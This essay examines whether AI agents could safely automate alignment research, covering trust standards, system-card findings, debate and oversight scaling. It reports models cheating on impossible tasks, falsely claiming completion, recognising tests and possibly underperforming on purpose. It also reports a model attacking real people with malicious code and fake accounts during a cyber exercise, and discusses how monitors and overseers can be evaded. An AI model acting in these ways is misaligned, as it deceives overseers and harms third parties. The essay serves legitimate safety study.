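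Much research may not depend on rare insights. Anthropic points out that ideas that transform AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Alignment research might be similar. If so, AI agents could help because money can buy tens of thousands of them but can't quickly produce that many trained researchers. This is one reply to sceptics who argue that if large amounts of ordinary research were enough, somebody could pay for it now without waiting for AI.

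In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano thinks the alignment field has been too small for its lack of success to prove much. But he concedes that faster research doesn't make the problem go away, because whatever stops people from solving alignment may also stop an AI.

Extra copies of an AI also share the same blind spots. A reader of Leike's essay adds that the copies make the judgements behind their shared mistakes throughout the work, such as when choosing which results to plot and which oddities to mention. This makes the mistakes hard to find by checking a few important decisions. Using models from several companies might help, unless the companies trained them on similar data in similar ways.

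### Whether an AI that could do it would already be dangerous

Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to use. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people have to solve the problem at some minimum level of difficulty, and he sees no way for everyone to retreat to weak systems and safe problems. Soares takes a similar view of research in general. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, an account of their late 2022 conversation, Holden Karnofsky reports that Soares sees deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research, including alignment research, would be dangerous.

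Filan put a version of this argument to Leike. He said that an AI with the creativity, planning ability and knowledge of AI failures needed for the research already sounds dangerous, and that if people have managed to make it safe, it is unclear what problems are left for it to solve.

Leike answered that plenty of work would remain, because a superintelligence would take on every kind of task, not just research its makers know well. He added that people would want much more confidence in it than a set of experiments can provide.

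Leike said that the danger depends on the order in which models acquire different skills, and that people can measure this. The skills to watch are a model's ability to lie consistently, break through security to copy itself elsewhere, and persuade an engineer to help it do so, rather than its knowledge of facts. Developers could test a model for these skills and compare the results with how much it helps their research. If it became very helpful while still bad at escaping, they could use it. This would work only if the model didn't hide its abilities during the tests.

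Leike also thought the AI could do without long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results. Filan doubted this would be enough to automate 99.9% of the work, because choosing the next experiment well means keeping the whole purpose of the research in mind. Leike replied that people could state that purpose in the instructions. They could still train the AI by rating each suggestion when it was made, without waiting years to see whether the project succeeded. An AI trained this way might be less capable, but its makers could accept that because it wouldn't have to compete with other products.

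Developers have since given agents more autonomy. The agents in the April experiment did better when they planned their own work, and those in the August study pursued a single score for up to two days. The researchers chose to work this way, and they might have accepted weaker agents if the more autonomous ones had seemed dangerous. But in early trials, fixed steps hurt performance enough that Wen and colleagues dropped them, and a company in a race would feel more pressure to do the same.

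Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that AI will be useful for alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks models will make small contributions by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes long before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Christiano expects the first very powerful systems to learn from small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, much as Leike had proposed.

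The experiments of 2026 support the first part of this. Models that could not have overpowered anyone produced useful alignment methods, some of which worked on larger models. Yudkowsky could accept this and still object, because his claim is about the research needed to make a superintelligence safe. Faults in small models may be the sort of safe, weak problem that he thinks people must go beyond. A series of results in which each AI helped align a stronger one, and the methods kept working, would count against him. The test with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 covers one very small step in such a series.

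Carlsmith suggests an order of work that uses the abilities AI has already shown. People would first automate the alignment research that they can check by experiment or formal proof, and do a very large amount of it. They would then use the results to help them safely automate conceptual research, which they can't check in either way. The first automated researcher wouldn't have to be a genius, but the checkable research would have to make a later system trustworthy enough to do the conceptual research. Yudkowsky would deny that it can, and experiments so far have not tested it.

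## Whether people can build the first trustworthy system

Carlsmith's sequence begins with an AI that does alignment research people can check. People have to trust the AI at least enough to use it for that research. Whether they can build such an AI depends a good deal on how trustworthy it has to be.

### How high the standard is

A fully friendly AI would have to handle even questions that people have never settled, such as how much the living owe to future generations. An AI that does alignment research only has to do its research honestly, avoid scheming, and let people correct it or shut it down.

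An AI like this could have poor judgement about politics and still report accurately that its new training method had failed two tests out of five. If it also accepts correction, people can repair faults they didn't foresee when they built it. But this weaker aim is still demanding, because the AI has to be honest even when it has wasted a week's work, and thousands of copies may have to stay honest for months.

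The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine requires that the first agent not be scheming, because a schemer could sabotage the research meant to make its successor safe. They don't count occasional cheating for a better score as scheming, which makes the requirement easier to meet. But people would have trouble building on the results of an agent that cheated whenever a research task was hard.

Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) sets a standard by comparing AI agents with the people they would replace. A company has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen without anyone deciding to do it, as Conitzer also warns, for example once agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day.

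Clymer argues that passing the buck to AI agents is safer than keeping human oversight if two conditions hold. The capability condition is that the agents are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task, including spotting where they might be wrong. The trust condition is that the agents are more trustworthy than those people. They must be about as safe as they appear to be, and stay that way until the task is finished.

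The agents only have to be as safe as the human staff who would otherwise do the work, and those staff also make mistakes, leak secrets and could even sabotage it. But agents could meet this standard and still be very dangerous if the human staff would have been even more dangerous.

Clymer expects the capability condition to be fairly easy to check. A developer could use the agents for several months, or leave a year of safety research out of their training data and see whether they rediscovered it. Trust is harder to establish. Clymer mainly argues that agents will probably behave as well at work as they did in tests if the work resembles the tests and the agents aren't hiding bad aims. A sudden change in behaviour between two similar situations would be strange unless some adversary was behind it.

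No practical test resembles years of research, however. Clymer suggests that people check how the agents behave at the start, and that the agents then test one another on gradually harder work. For this to be as safe as human oversight, the agents must not all go wrong for the same reasons. If they were all copies of one model, a persuasive bad idea could convince all of them, leaving none to object.

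Clymer also describes fallbacks in case the evidence of good aims is weak. Agents could monitor one another so that several would have to misbehave at almost the same moment to avoid detection. Developers could also reward agents for good behaviour, although this works only if the agents respond to rewards much as people do. Clymer thinks the monitoring is brittle and would use it as a second layer of defence.

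### The case that people can meet it

The people overseeing a human-level AI are about as capable as it is, so they can follow most of its experiments and repeat the ones they doubt. Unlike an employer with an employee, they can also put the same model through the same situation thousands of times and read much of its reasoning.

OpenAI measured one of these advantages for the GPT-5.5 system card, the report on abilities and safety tests released with the model. Testers told the model to control its written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to 50,000 characters, GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked will probably also struggle to keep that reasoning from revealing a plot.

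People can also learn from mistakes while they are still small. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike says developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. Researchers practise on "model organisms", controlled settings in which they provoke misbehaviour in real models and see which remedies work.

Carlsmith doubts that a lack of research ability will be the obstacle for long. An AI able to take control from people could probably do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would eventually need to do so to align its own successors. So before any such takeover, somebody would probably have an AI that could do the research. The difficulty would be getting it to do that work safely, possibly in a short time.

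### Why human level may not be safe enough

An AI can deceive people without being better than them at everything. GPT-5.5 did not reach OpenAI's threshold for "High" ability in AI self-improvement, roughly that of a good mid-career research engineer. But Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found that GPT-5.5 beat human scores on every hard sabotage task for which Apollo had human data.

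Leike's plan was to use models that became very helpful before they became dangerous, but GPT-5.5's skills seem to have developed in a less convenient order. However, the sabotage tests measured what the model could do, and Apollo found no evidence that it posed a much higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

Good behaviour in tests doesn't prove good aims, because a schemer, a system that hides bad aims, also has a strong reason to behave well in them. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new system is scheming, and that an honest system would pass their tests 99% of the time. If a schemer would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.6%. If a schemer can usually recognise a test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

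Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found clear signs in GPT-5.5's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. One test gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on purpose. It scored 99.6%, which looks honest, but it showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of those samples. That makes it hard to say what it would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

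### Cheating and false reports

Claude Opus 4.7 cheats 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and 12.5% of the time when the instructions tell it not to cheat, according to All Things How's summary of the model's system card. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for that model and the older Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cheats by default | Cheats when told not to |
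|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The second column shows real progress in following an explicit ban. But a researcher shouldn't need one, and the default rate has hardly changed. Impossible tasks are an extreme case in ordinary programming, but they may be common in alignment research, where nobody knows in advance which problems can be solved.

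False reports are a more direct failure of honesty. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples. The rates for the earlier models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 7% and 10%. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on any of Apollo's other tests for covert action.

OpenAI also replayed real coding sessions from inside the company, letting GPT-5.5 take the next turn with simulated tools. An AI monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a 3 in about 0.01% of cases, the same as for GPT-5.4, and never gave a 4. That rate is low for one assistant, but at Clymer's 10,000 tasks a day, with the same risk per task, it would mean about one serious incident a day.

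The monitor could also miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. It caught 97.6% of known cases at level 3. When OpenAI removed the description of the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95% of level-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3, and human reviewers look mainly at cases rated 3 or 4.

Newer models have not always behaved better than older ones, so a company with a fairly well-behaved model can't count on the next version to be as good. OpenAI estimated from the replayed sessions that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6 Astra did look better. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as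 many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the Sol version of GPT-5.6.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. Williams's worry isn't proof, but deliberate underperformance would be especially harmful in an AI that does alignment research. Fewer flags are also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model has become better at avoiding them.

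### A model that did well in tests and then misbehaved

Before its release, Claude Mythos 5 did well in alignment tests. Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other earlier models.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, so there was one case in the other 79 runs.

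In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but considered the incident serious.

To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

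Mythos 5 was pursuing the task it had been given, so this isn't clear evidence of a hidden objective. But it ignored the limits of that task despite saying it understood the harm. An automated researcher with the same habit might decide that a safety rule didn't apply to its experiment and give a plausible but false reason. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in other companies' models, and warn that invalid justifications like these could make monitoring harder.

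Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement. The improvement would bring people closer to a trustworthy system only if it came from better training.

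Such severe misconduct does seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In all four, the testers had told the model it had no internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on the honesty of Claude models, which is in doubt.

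### Safe because of limited ability

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low, partly because it thought they were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company acknowledged that the models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

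METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

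Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. But the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic would apply much less to the first automated researcher. A model can be safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, but the plan needs one about as good as the best human researchers, so people would have to rely on its alignment and their safeguards. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the same problem. Anthropic called that model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but thought it likely also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more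 harm when it misbehaves.

It is unclear how long limited ability will remain a reason for confidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model is still well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents made it less certain. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

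### Researchers who think current methods will do

Some researchers are much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left AI safety work in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

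According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso argues that models now learn a good deal about human values from the human writing they are trained on, so developers don't have to teach values from nothing. He also thinks people can recover from many failures at alignment and learn from them. A new model is expensive to build, improves fairly slowly during training and is only somewhat better than the last one, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Transformer also reports that Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected and is hopeful about using weaker, aligned models to watch stronger ones.

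Both men reached these views before the incidents of July 2026. Mythos 5's conduct counts somewhat against the argument from human writing, since the model could often state that an attack would harm real people and carried it out anyway. Understanding human values helps an AI that wants to act on them, but it doesn't make the AI want to. The argument from repeated failure has held up better, because nobody suffered lasting harm in the AISI incident and people studied it in detail afterwards.

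Leike replies to the optimists that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expect the hardest problems to come with systems smarter than people. This is a strong objection to the claim that alignment as a whole is nearly solved, but a weaker one to the claim that people can build the first automated researcher, because that system only has to be about human-level and people would build it under conditions closer to easy mode.

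Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also thinks safe AI is possible, doubts that companies will achieve it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try and could fall to 7% with enough political will and investment in safety. In their view, a company could fail to build a trustworthy first system even if the methods for building one existed.

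The evidence so far supports using current models as supervised research assistants. They do useful work, they usually follow explicit rules, and testers have found little sign that they pursue hidden long-term objectives. Developers can use such a model for research they can check, as long as they limit what the model can access and expect some of the results to be false.

None of the models tested in 2026 has clearly met the standard for working without effective human oversight. A model that lies about finishing 29% of impossible tasks should not be trusted to do research unsupervised, let alone to direct it. Better training may well correct that fault. But Clymer's trust condition also requires people to know that a model is about as safe as it looks, and this is becoming harder to establish as models get better at recognising tests.

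## How people can check safety research done by an AI

An AI that does safety research and reports its results honestly can still be wrong about what they mean. In most sciences, such a mistake wastes time until later work corrects it. When the research is about whether the next AI system is safe, people may switch that system on because of the mistake. So they need a way to check the research even if they trust the AI that did it.

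In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each round of research ends with a safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. They define "safe" as not scheming. The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated. If a hundred assessments each put the chance of scheming at 1%, about one of the hundred agents should be a schemer. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people can judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

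If the first agent is scheming, it could sabotage the plan. The plan could also fail because agents and people find no way to align Agent N+1, but then they would know they had failed and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with a third possibility, that the research contains errors nobody detects. People would then deploy a misaligned agent while believing they had good evidence that it was safe. This could happen even if no agent schemed.

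### Why an AI's mistakes are harder to spot

Alignment research involves many hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. The lack of a clear test isn't a problem in itself, since people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to state an exact rule for deciding. It is much harder to judge what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1. Researchers can't avoid such judgements, because the only direct test would be to put the agent where it could do serious harm and see whether it did. They have to test substitutes, such as honesty in conversation, and judge how much these reveal about the agent.

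Human scientists also get such judgements wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and it took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 to change their minds. That error could safely wait for correction, but an overconfident safety assessment might do damage before anyone corrects it.

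Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to catch than a person's, partly because of how people train it. If people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they miss. Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes errors of each kind at the same rates. The number that reviewers catch falls from 91 to about 10, but the number they miss falls only from 19 to about 9. Reviewers who went by the errors they caught would think the research had become nine times as reliable, when it had become only about twice as reliable.

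An AI may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, it might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers can learn to look for that. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that reviewers would never think to check.

Reviewers also can't find errors in arguments they can't follow, and they will be under pressure to hurry because agents produce so much research.

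Early on, people would still make most of the important judgements, including what to measure, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents. Later, agents would also invent the measures, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

### Ten papers that count as one

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose people start with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, and Agent N produces ten papers, each with results that are three times as likely if Agent N+1 is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to one, and the risk of scheming is about 0.002%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, so that together they provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds are three to one and the risk is 25%.

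Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Even a small chance that the theory is wrong greatly increases the risk. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that if the theory is wrong, a scheming agent would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The risk is then just under 5%, over two thousand times what it would be if the papers were independent. Another hundred papers based on the theory would hardly lower the risk, but one good test of the theory might.

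Research by AI is likely to contain more of these connections between papers than research by people, because copies of an agent share blind spots. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal workings. Others can be impossible to see by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are unrelated when compared in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

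A new capability can also suddenly cause separate papers to fail together. If Agent N+1 learns to interfere with its own training, the argument in every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

An assessment based on fewer papers would be easier to get right, but if people ask an agent to choose the most important papers, they have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only this set and try to predict the original conclusions, and its success would show how much the set had preserved. People could then check the smaller set carefully. However, if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, a faithful smaller set would probably share it too.

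### Research that experiments or proofs can check

Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In some areas, they only have to see whether a number, such as a model's score on a test, went up. In what he calls normal science, they can check a claim against experiments or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can only think about a claim and argue over it. This includes philosophy, long-range forecasting and much of the work on how future AI systems might fail.

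Whether research counts as normal science here depends on how people can check it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of research, since scientists have a good record of agreeing on what is right, much better than that of philosophers and political thinkers.

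Automating research that people can check first, as Carlsmith suggests, could give them better ways of judging the rest. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge such work well themselves, could use the AI to reproduce them. Developers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed. An AI that was good at experimental research could devise and run many such tests, and people could then use the methods that worked best to judge conceptual alignment research.

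Carlsmith argues that people wouldn't necessarily have to do much conceptual research to make the first AI researcher safe, just as they wouldn't necessarily have to do much physics to build an AI that automates physics. He accepts that the safety case for the first researcher would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much AI help.

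The boundary between checkable and conceptual research may be less clear than the plan requires, though. An agent that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. People could repeat its experiment, get the same results and still misinterpret them. Methods that work on string theory might also fail on questions about superintelligence, where nobody has an answer to compare with.

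People can also judge research partly by who produced it, so evidence that an AI isn't scheming makes its research easier to check. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and an ordinary person would struggle to invent such a story. A superintelligence could invent one easily, so the same details would prove much less. An employer who can catch honest mistakes in an employee's code, but not deliberate ones, can still rely on the code if there is good evidence that the employee is honest.

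### Whether people can judge work they could not do

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues that the main obstacle is the ignorance of the people asking for help. It starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible, and a less honest expert could hand over something that looked right.

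Someone might ask a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. An engineer examines the model and finds that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the engineer's boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, and its answer had nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. People who don't notice a mistake can't learn from it, so trying again won't help. He advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding helps.

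The usual reply is that judging work is easier than producing it, as Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most people can tell who won a chess game without being able to play like the winner. Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in all. Even so, separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

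Leike acknowledges that the rule has exceptions, especially when someone is trying to mislead the reviewer. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in a model's training can plant a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss the flaw. The advantage may also shrink if reviewers can't try things out, such as when they suspect a program is too dangerous to run. Writing a new program might then be easier than finding a flaw hidden in the old one.

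Judging a solution may be too hard for people even where it is easier than producing one. On the invented scale used earlier, the best human researchers have an ability of 100. If producing a solution takes 130, people can safely ask an AI for it, as Leike hopes, if judging it takes 90, but not if judging it takes 110. Whether people can judge the solutions probably depends on the kind of research.

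An experiment could show how well people can now find flaws in safety research done by an AI. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers AI-written work with planted flaws, without telling them about the flaws, and count how many they find. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we would have little reason to expect them to find complex ones. The proposal's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with an agent's help.

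### Debate between AI systems

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that help people, or weaker AI systems, supervise systems more capable than themselves. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, proposed with two colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for weak points. The judge might have to check only the one step on which the two sides disagree.

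In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised the share of human judges who chose the correct one of two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

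Debate was less reliable when the judge was a weaker AI. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That fall could be due to chance. The reliability of AI judges matters because people could not judge every debate if thousands of agents were doing research.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model answered programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the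 judge did less checking when it had a critic. These differences plausibly explain when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The trick moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But training a debater to win would also select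 for tricks that work.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this. With the critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. It also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy, because researchers wouldn't know when to stop training on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

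In early trials, however, the judge favoured long criticisms, and the critic soon learned to win almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a 150-word limit, which also made it harder for the critic to explain a complicated mistake. They noticed the problem partly because they could compare the judge's decisions with the right answers, which people who used debate for alignment research often couldn't do.

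Some theorists have tried to design debate rules under which an honest debater provably wins. This is difficult when an argument is so tangled that even the honest debater can't point to the flaw. A recent design, prover-estimator debate, tries to handle such arguments, but according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), its guarantees hold only on average and under weaker assumptions about how well the debaters have settled on their best strategies.

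Bowkis and colleagues think debate still lacks a good way to handle correlated evidence. Debate was designed for claims that follow from a chain of reasoning, where one bad step refutes the whole argument, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings. In the example of the ten papers, an honest debater could successfully defend every paper, and the judge could still conclude that the risk was 0.002%. The debate would help only if the opposing debater noticed the shared assumption and the judge understood how much it mattered.

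### What happens as the ability gap grows

Bootstrapping needs oversight to work many times in a row, with each system checking a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping, and measured how skill in each role changed with the models' general ability.

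Engels and colleagues rated ability on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using whatever number of steps worked best.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
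| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

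Breaking the gap into smaller steps helps only if overseeing is sufficiently easier than evading oversight. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If an overseer has an 800-point advantage against an opponent of equal ability, checking the final system directly succeeds 24% of the time, while five steps of 200 points all succeed 86% of the time. If the overseer has no such advantage, one large step succeeds about 0.3% of the time, while five smaller steps all succeed only 0.08% of the time, because the overseer will probably lose at each step.

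Greater general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, the game most like checking an AI researcher's code, it helped the opponent more. However, this was because more capable models were more likely to write a fault that worked, not because they were better at hiding faults.

These estimates are rough. The models were told to deceive and had no hidden aims of their own, the games were much simpler than real research, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well today's systems would do. Still, the estimates suggest that people can't assume oversight will keep working just because each system checks one only slightly more capable than itself.

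### Dividing the judgement into parts

People might be able to judge a difficult piece of research by dividing it into questions they can answer. To assess Agent N+1, for example, one person could check whether an experiment's code did what the paper described, another could check the statistics, and a third could check whether the model in the experiment resembled Agent N+1. AI systems could help choose and answer the questions.

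Carlsmith doubts that dividing up the task always works. A large team with no training in physics probably couldn't judge a new string theory paper, however finely someone divided the task, and experts might be in the same position with research far beyond their own. Judging research at the level of the best human experts should be much easier, and the first automated researcher would need only that.

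Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems with dividing the task into smaller questions. First, some of these questions will still be matters of judgement, including whether the model in the experiment resembles Agent N+1. Dividing the task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Second, somebody has to combine the answers, and this may be as hard as the original question if they are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Engineers sometimes draw diagrams of how the pieces of evidence in a safety case depend on one another, which would help with the connections that people already know about.

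### Generalising from easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge the hardest research, they might train an AI on work they can judge and hope that what it learns carries over to the harder work. Training it on poor judgements can do harm. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites studies in which mistaken human supervision made models worse than before, or more convincing without making them more accurate.

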